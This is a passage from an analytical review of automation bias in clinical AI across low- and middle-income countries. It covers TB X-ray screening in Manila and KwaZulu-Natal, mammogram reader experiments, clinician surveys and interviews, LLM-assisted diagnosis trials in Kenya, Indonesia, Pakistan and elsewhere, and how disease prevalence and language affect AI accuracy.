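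In this arrangement, a radiologist can disagree with the software's positive results but seldom sees its negative ones. The published accounts differ on whether staff could overrule a low score. Phillips and colleagues describe a route in which people with low scores and no symptoms go straight to the exit. Carnimeo and colleagues allow for referrals based on a radiologist's reading, and quote a staff member who welcomed being able to override the software. Neither study counts the overrides, so it is not known how often staff overrode the software or whether they were right to do so.

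Records alone might not show disagreement either. One radiologist told Phillips and colleagues about X-rays that scored above the threshold but looked normal. The form called for specific findings, and the radiologist sometimes ticked the ones the software indicated "even though I don't agree". The radiologist had checked the image and reached a different view, so this is not automation bias, but an acceptance rate calculated from the forms would count it as agreement.

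Other staff said that when their own assessment differed from the software's, they examined the patient more thoroughly. The software also gave them a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking suspicious areas, but this could be confusing. For example, two X-rays with scores of 95 and 94 had very different heatmaps. The programme told staff to base referrals on the score.

In KwaZulu-Natal, the software also read each X-ray first, but a radiologist later read every X-ray without knowing the software's score. If the radiologist saw an abnormality in someone the software had not referred, staff went to that person's home to collect sputum. The radiologist's reading was an independent check on low scores, but it came late. In the pilot, the team followed up 131 people this way and never got a sample from 22 of them. In Tondo, where people move often to find work, a late correction might reach an even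 smaller share of people.

The radiologist read the X-rays of 19 of the 99 people with confirmed TB as normal. These 19 people had given sputum because of their score or their symptoms. If the radiologist had been able to cancel referrals, some of these cases would have been missed. Letting staff add tests but not cancel them would prevent this, although a laboratory limited to 30 samples a day would have to make room for the extra samples.

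A negative sputum test does not always prove the software wrong. Eneogu and colleagues followed up people who had scored 80 or more but tested negative, and found 11 more TB cases. The first test may have missed the disease, or the disease may have developed later. Researchers who counted these 11 scores as false alarms on the day of screening would have underrated the software and judged a clinician who ignored it to be correct.

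Asking a person to review every positive result could create a different problem, under-reliance on the software. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* compares software with radiologists' earlier reports on 93,319 people in Yichang, China. The software flagged 13,515 people, including 229 of the 273 with confirmed TB. The radiologists had suspected TB in only 679, including 70 of the 273. They never saw the software's results, so the comparison doesn't measure deference. But a radiologist who checked all 13,515 flags would find one confirmed case for every 59 flags. They might start to dismiss flags out of habit, and could then miss many of the 159 cases that only the software had picked up.

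Patients can defer to the software too. A man screened in Tondo told Phillips and colleagues that a computerized reading "doesn't make mistakes", and some participants thought a score below the threshold meant they had no disease. Patients who believe this may ignore a cough that starts a month later.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Software can grade photographs of the retina and decide who needs to see an eye specialist. Sánchez describes a trial of one such system in 900 people with diabetes, in which no specialist reviewed the result at the clinic. The software detected 87.2% of cases, so it would miss about 13 of every 100 people with retinopathy. It correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

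A nurse who takes the photographs may be less able to catch these mistakes than a radiologist in Manila, because grading a retina takes specialist training. She can still judge whether the photograph is sharp and whether the patient has trouble seeing. If the AI finds no disease in a patient whose sight is failing, the nurse has good reason to refer them anyway, but she can do so only if the programme allows it.

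The nurse also has to decide what to do when the software cannot grade a blurred retinal photograph. Treating a missing result as a sign that the eye is healthy would be an omission error, like those that Jabbour and colleagues saw when their AI system withheld predictions. Referring every such patient is safer for their eyes, but it may mean a long journey for someone whose retina is healthy. The accuracy figures do not show which choice nurses make. To find out, a programme would have to record retakes, referrals and patients who leave without a result.

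### Readers who see wrong AI output

When a person does read the image, the effect of a wrong suggestion can be large. The best-known evidence is the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, from a high-income country, in which 27 radiologists rated each image on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Sánchez gives the results by experience, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* adds the middle group:

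| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | about 80% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so a supervisor who saw only those results could not have told which radiologists depended on the AI. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then misread more than half of the mammograms.

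These figures are a poor guide to how much harm an AI system would do in a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions and included an unusually large share of wrong ones. Each radiologist still saw only 12 wrong suggestions, so a single mammogram could change an individual's score by 8 percentage points, and each group had few radiologists. A wrong rating on the scale might not always change the woman's care. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the study has no baseline.

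With a figure for unaided accuracy, one could work out how often an AI system can be wrong before it does more harm than good:

Break-even error rate = (accuracy with right suggestions − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with right suggestions − accuracy with wrong suggestions)

If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 70% without AI, their break-even rate is 16% (9.7 ÷ 59.9). If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 78%, theirs is 12% (4.3 ÷ 36.8). On these assumptions, the very experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better, but fewer wrong suggestions are enough to cancel their benefit from the AI, because correct suggestions help them so little.

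*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This is direct evidence of harm from wrong AI output, but it comes from very few readers, some of whom may only have moved from "unremarkable" to slight suspicion.

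Readers who change an assessment after seeing AI output may still be using their own judgment. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI. AI output that matches a reader's mistaken diagnosis could therefore make the mistake harder to correct by raising the reader's confidence, even though the data would show no change in diagnosis.

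AI can bring an overall benefit even if its wrong suggestions cause large losses. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so there was no sign that the radiologists had begun to miss more. But the trial tested a real system used by specialists in a well-equipped screening programme.

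Using AI may also weaken doctors' skills. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% when they worked without it after using it routinely. Something else may have changed over the same period, so this is weak evidence. Still, the radiologists in Manila now see far fewer normal X-rays, and they might find it harder to take over if the software failed.

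### Reader studies from LMICs

Few reader studies from LMICs report results separately for correct and incorrect AI output. Sánchez searched four databases in English, Spanish and Portuguese in mid-2026 and found no study from Latin America that met the review's criteria, which covered more than this kind of study.

The pathology study by Guo and colleagues in China and the breast-imaging experiment by Atman and colleagues in Türkiye are two exceptions, although the medical residents in the Turkish experiment worked from written reports, not the images. Atman and colleagues counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so their count, like other agreement rates, can include mistakes the residents would have made without the AI.

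Neither study included radiographers, nurses or general doctors, who often have to act on AI results when no specialist is available. Researchers could test them without risk to patients by using stored X-rays from people with known sputum results. Each participant would decide whom to refer, first from the image and symptoms alone and later with an AI score that was sometimes wrong. Including wrongly low scores would matter most, because a sputum test can correct a false alarm, but a patient sent home after a low score would not be tested.

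## What clinicians say about trusting and checking AI

Experiments and clinic records show what people did with AI advice but seldom why, so researchers have to ask them. *The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 373 medical students, doctors and teaching staff in Pakistan in May 2026. Of these, 59% said they usually don't verify AI output before using it, and only 1% said they verify nearly all of it.

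### Checking habits in Pakistan

The survey was mostly about research and academic writing, where respondents used AI to find references, interpret data and edit manuscripts. A doctor who never checks a reference might still check a drug dose, so the 59% does not estimate how many Pakistani doctors would accept a wrong diagnosis from AI.

Many respondents also knew little about hallucination, where an AI system invents content and presents it as fact. Two in five had never heard that AI can fabricate scientific information such as references. When Sajjad and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if they found one invented reference in an AI-written text, 54% said they would remove it and keep using the rest, while 27% said they would check everything else first.

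| Role | Usually don't verify | Had never heard that AI can fabricate information |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students (99) | 74% | 41% |
| House officers, who are newly qualified doctors (62) | 65% | 52% |
| Residents (106) | 46% | 28% |
| Physicians (63) | 56% | 51% |
| Faculty (42) | 57% | 33% |

Students checked least, but house officers and physicians knew least about fabrication, so ignorance of the problem can't fully explain why people didn't check. Training in research methods made little difference. Of those with training, 56% usually didn't check, compared with 62% of those without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

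The researchers recruited people through social media, and 97% of respondents had taken part in research, so the sample is weak evidence about doctors in rural clinics. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the 373 respondents, 320 said they had found an error in AI output and changed how they used AI as a result, yet 221 said they usually don't verify the output. At least 168 people (320 + 221 − 373), or 45%, therefore said both. They may have stopped using AI for certain tasks without checking its output more carefully on others, or they may have given the answer they thought sounded responsible.

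### The authority of the machine

Clinicians are more likely to defer to AI when they believe it has authority. The clearest examples come from two older studies of community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. In one, *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) sent 21 workers a video about an imaginary app that diagnosed pneumonia by scanning a baby with a phone camera, then interviewed them by telephone. The video mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes, but 17 workers said they would trust it. Six said they would believe the app over their own diagnosis if the two disagreed.

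Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, gave 35 workers a mock app for detecting jaundice in newborns and let them try it on dolls coloured yellow. Workers compared the app to a thermometer, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". Unlike a thermometer, the app was supposed to be making a prediction, and a worker who mistakes a prediction for a measurement has little reason to check it. The app also displayed coloured pictures of the body areas that had supposedly led to its answer. Almost all the workers found these confusing, but the pictures still increased their trust in the app. When a picture conflicted with what they knew about jaundice, they began to doubt their own knowledge.

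None of these workers used a real diagnostic app in the studies, and few had heard of AI beforehand. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on AI training for Indian health workers, still relies on these studies to warn that such workers may defer to wrong output.

Workers who trusted the app did not always plan to accept its diagnosis. In the pneumonia interviews, 15 of the 21 felt sure they would recognize a wrong diagnosis, and they planned to repeat the scan until the result matched their own diagnosis. Repeating scans would correct some of the app's errors, but it could also lead a mistaken worker to reject a correct answer. Suppose the app can only answer "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and is right in 80% of scans. If its errors were independent, a worker with the wrong diagnosis would have a 49% chance of getting at least one matching result in three scans (1 − 0.8³). The real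 chance would probably be lower, because repeated scans of the same child would tend to give the same answer.

More recent interviews suggest that deference depends on seniority. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions. A doctor in his second year of emergency medicine found the idea of AI prompts reassuring, like having "a silent supervisor". A senior cardiologist wanted to see the system work in his own hospital first. Junior and senior radiology residents in the Turkish experiment differed in a similar way, although many of the interviewees in Jordan were imagining AI tools they had not used.

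The authority can also come from an institution or from colleagues. A Jordanian oncology nurse said she would trust a tool if her hospital had verified it, because she could not evaluate an algorithm herself. *Medical Practitioners’ Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Zhu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 166 questionnaires completed in January 2024 by hospital staff and medical students in Lanzhou, in one of China's poorest provinces. Of seven possible influences, only the views and behaviour of colleagues and seniors significantly predicted willingness to use AI support. Being willing to use a tool differs from deferring to it, but a junior doctor whose seniors all rely on a tool may find its advice harder to reject.

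Researchers from PATH interviewed 42 staff at eight Penda Health clinics in Kenya for the study by Obong’o and colleagues. Seven recalled being sceptical or afraid when Penda introduced the on-request version of AI Consult, but confidence rose with experience, training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. Fourteen said its guidance was accurate most of the time. They may be right, but this belief could also make them complacent.

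### Time pressure

Lack of time can lead clinicians to ignore AI advice when getting it takes longer than checking it, or to accept it unchecked when checking takes longer. For *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed 22 clinicians at six clinics outside Beijing in 2019. The clinics' software, Brilliant Doctor, suggested three diagnoses with a confidence score for each. One way to use it was to click through about 50 screening questions, which took at least ten minutes. Clinicians had two to four minutes per patient and often had several other patients waiting in the room, so they rarely used the software. When it displayed many alerts in a scrolling box, they did not read them all.

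An LLM that reads existing notes takes much less effort to consult. Nine Penda staff said that AI Consult could lengthen visits, while 13 said that it saved time they would have spent getting a second opinion from a colleague. Staff chose the short summary for 61% of requests. It is quicker to read but may leave out the reasoning a clinician would need to spot a mistake.

When AI advice arrives quickly, checking it takes longer than getting it, so time pressure encourages clinicians to accept it unchecked. Half of the Pakistani respondents would put speed first even if some risk remained, compared with 21% who would put reliability first. But the survey can't show how many people skip checks because they are short of time, because the answer option for those who usually don't verify also included using AI mainly to save time, energy and effort. Anyone who chose it had to accept both statements.

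### Blame and professional autonomy

Fear of blame can also push clinicians either to follow the AI or to overrule it. The Jordanian cardiologist said that if he overruled the AI and the patient did badly, people would ask why he had not followed it, but if he followed wrong advice, he would still be responsible as the professional. Participants knew of no Jordanian law that settled who was liable, and many told Abu Assab and colleagues that without one they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. For them, at least, fear of blame favoured overruling the AI. The Chinese clinicians likewise said they had to verify the software's advice because they were accountable for the treatment.

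Staff with less power may find it harder to object. An intensive care nurse in Jordan said that she could not easily question a doctor's order if she thought the AI behind it was wrong: "Nurses carry risk but not authority." A nurse could therefore notice a doctor's commission error, in which the doctor follows incorrect AI advice, and not speak up. Her silence would look like agreement with the AI, although she was deferring to the doctor.

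In Lanzhou, perceived risk, which covered both harm to patients and legal trouble, did not significantly predict willingness to use AI. The sample was small and few participants knew the technology, so this is weak evidence that concern about blame doesn't affect willingness. Research cited in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that Indian community health workers valued diagnostic apps for quick access to medical knowledge but worried about errors and who would be held responsible for them.

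Clinicians who want to keep control of their own reasoning are more likely to ignore or override AI. One Chinese physician said that Brilliant Doctor's long questionnaire seemed designed to replace doctors, and gave up on it after a couple of attempts. Some Penda staff had also feared for their jobs, but one clinician said that AI Consult broadened their thinking. The design may explain part of the difference, since Penda's clinicians wrote their own notes first and chose when to ask for advice.

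### What patients expect

None of these interview studies included patients, so most of what researchers know about patients' influence here comes from health workers. Indian workers expected an app to make families take their diagnoses more seriously. That could lead workers to defer to the app, since a worker who has shown a mother its answer may find it awkward to contradict. The Kenyan clinicians who had already explained a treatment plan felt similarly awkward about changing it, but this encouraged them to ignore the AI.

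Some workers in the pneumonia interviews also feared that a visible disagreement with the app would damage patients' trust in them, although 19 of the 21 thought patients would trust them more than the app. Three said they would not tell patients about a malfunction or a disagreement. One would say she felt ill and come back later. This would give her time to check, but the family would not know that the diagnosis was in doubt.

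In the Chinese clinics, patients often wanted a conversation as much as a prescription, and many were sensitive to cost. Brilliant Doctor did not take income or insurance into account, so clinicians had reason to override suggestions their patients could not afford.

### Missing drugs and tests

Clinicians are more likely to override advice that their clinic can't carry out. One Chinese doctor described an older patient with bronchitis and shortness of breath. The software could suggest a CT scan, but the clinic had no scanner, so the doctor would refer the patient to a hospital. Penda clinicians told Obong’o and colleagues that AI Consult sometimes recommended drugs not sold in Kenya, or treatment for dehydration or diabetes that differed from the national protocol. Four reported that it had misidentified medicines, for example by classing a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

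Clinicians can override a mismatch only if they notice it. Another Chinese clinician followed Brilliant Doctor's dose of one tablet a day for tamsulosin, a prostate drug. The software's answer looked complete, and the clinician checked the drug's description in the pharmacy only after some patients with severe symptoms took two tablets without asking and said that it worked well. The description allowed one or two.

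A Jordanian pharmacist said that patients there often use herbal remedies without mentioning them, so the software can't warn about interactions with prescribed drugs. This could lead to an omission error.

### Nobody to ask

Clinicians who lack a colleague to consult have a reason to lean on AI, especially for unfamiliar diseases. Rural Chinese clinicians told Wang and colleagues that they seldom saw complicated cases and valued the software for suggesting diagnoses they might not have considered. Indian workers in remote villages hoped an app would spare families the journey to a hospital. That would be safe only if the app rarely missed a serious illness, because a family that stayed at home would not see a doctor who could correct the mistake.

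Clinicians can also consult AI instead of colleagues who are available. One Penda clinician said that staff used to go from room to room for a second opinion, and that AI Consult had reduced this. Unlike AI Consult, a colleague can examine the patient.

Many clinicians use AI to confirm a diagnosis they have already made. Ten of the Penda staff used AI Consult only occasionally, often for this purpose, and a Chinese clinician said he felt more confident when the software's diagnosis matched his. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the clinician may skip a test that would have revealed the mistake.

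These accounts make it plausible that isolation makes clinicians defer more to AI, but none of the researchers compared isolated clinicians with well-supported ones using the same tool. Penda's clinicians had colleagues nearby, and the Chinese clinics could refer patients to hospitals.

### Why stated reasons cannot give the size of the bias

Interviews can reveal reasons that logs don't record, such as a drug being out of stock or a nurse's fear of contradicting a doctor. But clinicians can't report errors they never noticed, and automation bias makes errors harder to notice. Penda's clinicians rated 31% of AI Consult's replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. Yet the physicians who reviewed detailed replies from the same version for Agweyu and colleagues found 7.8% of them potentially harmful. Clinicians may have missed the harmful parts, left bad replies unrated, or approved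 replies that were useful overall.

Favourable opinions are also a poor guide to the size of a benefit. Every clinician who answered the survey by Korom and colleagues said the automatic version of AI Consult had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, a reduction that not everyone would call substantial. In rural China, almost all the clinicians spoke well of software they rarely used. The Nigerian health workers almost never reported an error in the AI's feedback, yet they followed unhelpful recommendations nearly as often as helpful ones.

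When asked directly, six of the 21 Indian workers said they would believe the app over themselves. The question did not specify who was right, so their answers can't be used to calculate a harmful switch rate.

Self-report would be more informative if clinicians gave a reason immediately after each recorded decision. If a clinical officer dismissed a red alert and selected "drug not in stock", a reviewer would know that the officer had not overlooked it. Unchecked acceptance would be harder to detect this way, because few clinicians would admit to accepting advice they hadn't read.

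## Whether findings carry over from one country to another

Nearly all studies of how clinicians use AI advice took place in a single country. If the Kenyan and Nigerian results differ, the cause could be the country, the software, the staff or the way the researchers counted. One trial removed several of these differences by giving physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands the same LLM. It measured how much the LLM helped them, but not how they responded when its advice was wrong.

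### One LLM in three countries

*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* gives the overall results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 249 physicians to work through vignettes with or without GPT-4o. The trial ran from August 2024 to January 2025 at a university in Jakarta, a teaching hospital in Nairobi and a university in Maastricht. According to the trial's first registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Big Unknown* (2024), physicians with GPT-4o would be told to use it but not forced to. Those without it had no online resources either, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Big Unknown*, so the trial compared physicians who had GPT-4o with physicians relying on their own memory.

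Each vignette imitated a consultation in nine steps, from a first list of possible diagnoses to medication and follow-up. The researchers based the marking schemes on guidelines suited to each setting. A second paper, *How Large Language Models Can Affect Clinical Reasoning*, breaks the gains down by type of step. The table shows them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Score | Kenya | Indonesia | Netherlands |
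|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.0 (12.7 to 23.2) | 10.7 (5.7 to 15.7) | 7.2 (3.7 to 10.7) |
| Diagnosis | 15.1 (10.2 to 19.9) | 7.9 (4.0 to 11.8) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.4) |
| Information gathering | 17.1 (10.3 to 23.9) | 10.7 (4.2 to 17.1) | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.1) |
| Management | 27.3 (19.9 to 34.7) | 15.7 (8.6 to 22.9) | 12.3 (7.1 to 17.5) |

Kenyan physicians gained 18.0 points from access to GPT-4o and Dutch physicians gained 7.2, which narrowed the gap between them by about 11 points. The published intervals imply a range of roughly 4 to 17 points for the narrowing, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Indonesian gain was 3.5 points larger than the Dutch one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 11-point figure assumes that both Kenyan and Dutch physicians have GPT-4o. If only the Dutch physicians had it, the gap would grow by about 7 points.

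With the LLM, physicians' scores became more alike in Kenya and more spread out in Indonesia. Physicians who used the LLM more also gained more, but they chose how much to use it, so the heaviest users may have differed from the others in other ways.

These gains do not show whether physicians could tell good advice from bad. The researchers planted no errors in GPT-4o's advice and did not record physicians' answers before they saw it. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, the score is the weighted share of the marking scheme's items that appear in the physician's answer, and the formula includes no deduction for a wrong diagnosis or an unnecessary test. A physician who copied GPT-4o's entire list without checking it would therefore still score well. The large Kenyan gain could come from using the advice carefully or from accepting everything suggested by a model that was usually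 right.

Researchers could use the trial's chat logs to help separate these possibilities. They could find the cases in which GPT-4o suggested a wrong diagnosis and count how often physicians wrote it down. They could then compare that with how often physicians in the same country made the same mistake without the LLM.

### Why Pakistani physicians gained more than American ones

The largest contrast between countries comes from two separate trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians, about half of them still in specialist training. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by only 2 points, a result mentioned earlier as a possible example of under-reliance. In the Pakistani access trial, GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points.

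| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| LLM course required | No | Yes |
| Score without the LLM | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the LLM | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted gain | 2 points | 27.5 points |
| Lead of the LLM alone over physicians without it | 16 points | about 39 points |

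The Pakistani physicians' low starting scores explain part of the difference. Even by matching GPT-4 exactly, the American physicians would have gained only about 16 points, less than the Pakistani physicians' 27.5. But the American physicians achieved about an eighth of the gain available to them (2 ÷ 16), while the Pakistani physicians achieved about 70% (27.5 ÷ 39), so something besides room for improvement must also have contributed.

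Training is one possible explanation for the difference between the Pakistani and American results. All the Pakistani physicians had taken a course on LLMs, whereas 29 of the 50 Americans used an LLM less than once a month, if at all. Americans who used one more often gained 5 points and the others gained nothing, which would fit a benefit from practice. But the interval for the frequent users runs from −7 to 16, so this is very weak evidence. Kenyan physicians in the three-country trial were not required to take a course and still gained 18 points, though some of that gain might have disappeared if the comparison group had been able to look things up.

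Such a difference in resources can't explain the contrast between the American and Pakistani trials. Goh and colleagues let their comparison group use Google and UpToDate, a medical reference service. The Pakistani comparison group could use PubMed and Google without AI summaries, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*.

The Pakistani cases may have been harder. GPT-4o alone scored about 83% on them (71.4 + 11.5), while the older GPT-4 scored a median of 92% on the American cases. Stricter marking could also explain the lower score. But the models' scores differ by only 9 points, while the unaided physicians' scores differ by 31. Harder cases would explain the physicians' whole gap only if they were much harder for people than for LLMs.

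The scoring method is probably not the cause. The scheme in Akhtar's registration for the Pakistani trial is almost the same as the American one, with 2 points for the best final diagnosis and up to 2 for each next step. But the trials had different graders, who may not have been equally generous.

The trials also took place about a year apart and used different models. A better model could not have added much in the American trial, because GPT-4 already scored 92%. Physicians may have become more used to chatbots during that year, which could have affected the results regardless of the model. The date can't explain the differences within the three-country trial, where everyone used GPT-4o during the same six months.

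The American result resembles the Dutch one. Access to an LLM raised diagnostic scores by 1.4 points in the Netherlands and diagnostic reasoning by 2 points in the United States, and neither gain was statistically significant. Physicians who already diagnose well may get little diagnostic help from an LLM. But the Dutch physicians gained 12 points on management, so an LLM may still help them with other parts of their work.

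Sánchez points out that nobody has tested the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed for the small American gain. The physicians may have written poor prompts, clung to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. Only the last two involve how they judged the advice. The average gain could also be small even if physicians changed many diagnoses, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

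### A Spanish simulation with hidden advice

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured over-reliance more directly. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by an LLM. An AI assistant listened and generated possible diagnoses, but showed them to the physicians in only 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120 it ran in the background, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

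This hidden advice provided the baseline for the agreement rates mentioned earlier. Physicians' first diagnoses matched wrong suggestions in 56.9% of consultations (29 of 51) when physicians could see the suggestions and 40.4% (19 of 47) when they could not. Seeing a wrong suggestion seems to have raised agreement by about 17 percentage points. After adjustment, the confidence interval ran from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of 37, so the simulation did not establish whether over-reliance occurred.

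When the AI's suggestion was correct, physicians' first diagnoses matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they could see it and 47 of 73 (64%) if they could not, a difference of about 18 points. Seeing the advice thus appears to have moved physicians towards it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. They benefited overall because the AI was right in 62% of the consultations. The adjusted share of consultations in which one of the physician's three diagnoses was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6%.

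The simulation also suggests that a result may not carry over to an easier or harder set of patients in the same city. The AI raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest quarter. The researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians without AI often got wrong. This exaggerates the pattern, because some cases will have looked hard only because those physicians happened to do badly on them. The three-country trial found the reverse for management decisions, with GPT-4o's benefit smaller on demanding cases by 12 points for Kenyan physicians and 14 for Indonesian physicians. The two studies defined difficulty differently and scored different tasks, so neither pattern can safely be assumed to hold in a new clinic.

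The researchers chose difficult cases and barred physicians from looking anything up, so the average benefit is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary Spanish practice. They also list Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among their affiliations. The method would still be useful elsewhere. A clinic in Lahore or Kano could run an LLM for a month without showing staff its output, as Penda did for some of its clinicians in Nairobi, and learn how often its staff already make the LLM's mistakes.

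### The same clinicians with a less accurate AI

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the Pakistani access trial, told LUMS that the findings should apply to other countries with similar healthcare constraints, though other AI models still need testing. Similar constraints may not be enough, because a measured benefit or harm would carry over only if clinicians changed their answers in response to the AI about as readily and the AI was about as accurate on the new patients. The disease would also have to be about as common, the language about as easy for the model and the staff, and a test or referral about as likely to catch a mistake.

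A change in the AI's accuracy alone can turn a benefit into harm. In the original 100-case example, the clinician was right in 60 cases without the AI and 71 with it. Suppose clinicians at a second clinic are equally skilled and switch at the same rates, dropping a right answer for the AI's wrong one 40% of the time and a wrong answer for the AI's right one 50% of the time. But the AI there is right in only 40 cases, and the clinician is already right in 20 of them. Using the AI would then lose 16 right answers and gain 10, leaving the clinician right in 54 cases instead of 60.

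| | AI right in 80 cases | AI right in 60 cases | AI right in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither right | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful switches (40%) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Beneficial switches (50%) | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct with the AI | 71 | 62 | 54 |

In the second clinic, accuracy falls from 60 to 54 (60 − 16 + 10). The clinicians there receive wrong advice in many more of the cases they would have got right, though they are no more biased than those in the first clinic. The middle column shows that an AI no more accurate than the clinician can still help a little if the clinician follows it more readily when it is right than when it is wrong.

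The break-even point depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree:

Break-even share = harmful switch rate ÷ (harmful switch rate + beneficial switch rate) = 40% ÷ 90% = 44%

The AI was right in 75% of the disagreements in the first clinic (30 of 40) and 33% in the second (20 of 60). The second clinic is an extreme case for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a child has pneumonia, because an AI that is right only 40% of the time would do worse than a coin toss. The case is less extreme for an open question with dozens of possible diagnoses.

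The switch rates may also differ between countries. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists much more than very experienced ones, so a district staffed mainly by new graduates might have a higher harmful switch rate than a city hospital. The kind of mistake also matters, since clinicians in one country may catch an obvious error, such as a misread abbreviation, while those in another may accept a more plausible one.

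### Fewer patients with the disease, more false alarms

Prevalence is the share of people who have a disease at a given time. Even if software is exactly as accurate in two places, a lower prevalence makes each of its alarms less reliable. Suppose it detects 90% of people with a disease, correctly clears 90% of people without it, and screens 1,000 people in each place:

| | Prevalence of 10% | Prevalence of 1% |
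|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 50% | 92% |

For each sick person treated, a clinician who accepts every alarm also treats one healthy person in the first setting and 11 in the second. An experiment in the first setting could therefore make this deference look much less wasteful than it would be in the second. Clinicians who see 11 false alarms for every correct one may also start to ignore every alarm, and so lose the benefit of the nine correct ones.

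When software is moved to a place where the disease is more common, the number of sick people it wrongly clears rises from 1 to 10 per 1,000 screened. Staff who learned to trust an all-clear in the low-prevalence clinic would make more omission errors if they kept trusting it as much. Omission errors could also rise within one clinic when the rains bring malaria.

The software's ability to detect disease may also change, because patients in one place may arrive sicker than those in another or have other illnesses that alter the signs of the disease. The calculation accounts only for differences in prevalence.

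### Advice in Kinyarwanda

Most of the trials on written cases and the Kenyan and Nigerian clinic studies used an LLM in countries where physicians train in English, but many community health workers do not work in English. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, tested how well LLMs answer questions in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda.

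Researchers asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions about typical patients, and collected 5,609 usable ones. Five LLMs answered them, as did Rwandan general practitioners and nurses. Experts then rated the answers to 506 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as whether an answer left out important information or showed an understanding of the local context.

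Four of the five models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. They still scored higher than the clinicians, whose answers were shorter. When the questions were in English, Google's Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners, more than five times the average drop from English to Kinyarwanda. The fifth model, Meditron-70B, which was built for medicine, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. A health service that chose a model from its English results could therefore have picked one that its staff could not use in Kinyarwanda.

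An average drop of 0.15 points may not be harmless, because it could come from slightly worse wording in most answers or from dangerous mistakes in a few. The experts also rated different questions in the two languages, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda, so part of the drop may come from the questions.

The LLMs also received better questions than they would in the field. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings (21%) for reasons such as poor sound or missing essential details, and linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. A health worker dictating a question amid background noise would have no linguist to correct the transcript if the software transcribed the name of a drug wrongly.

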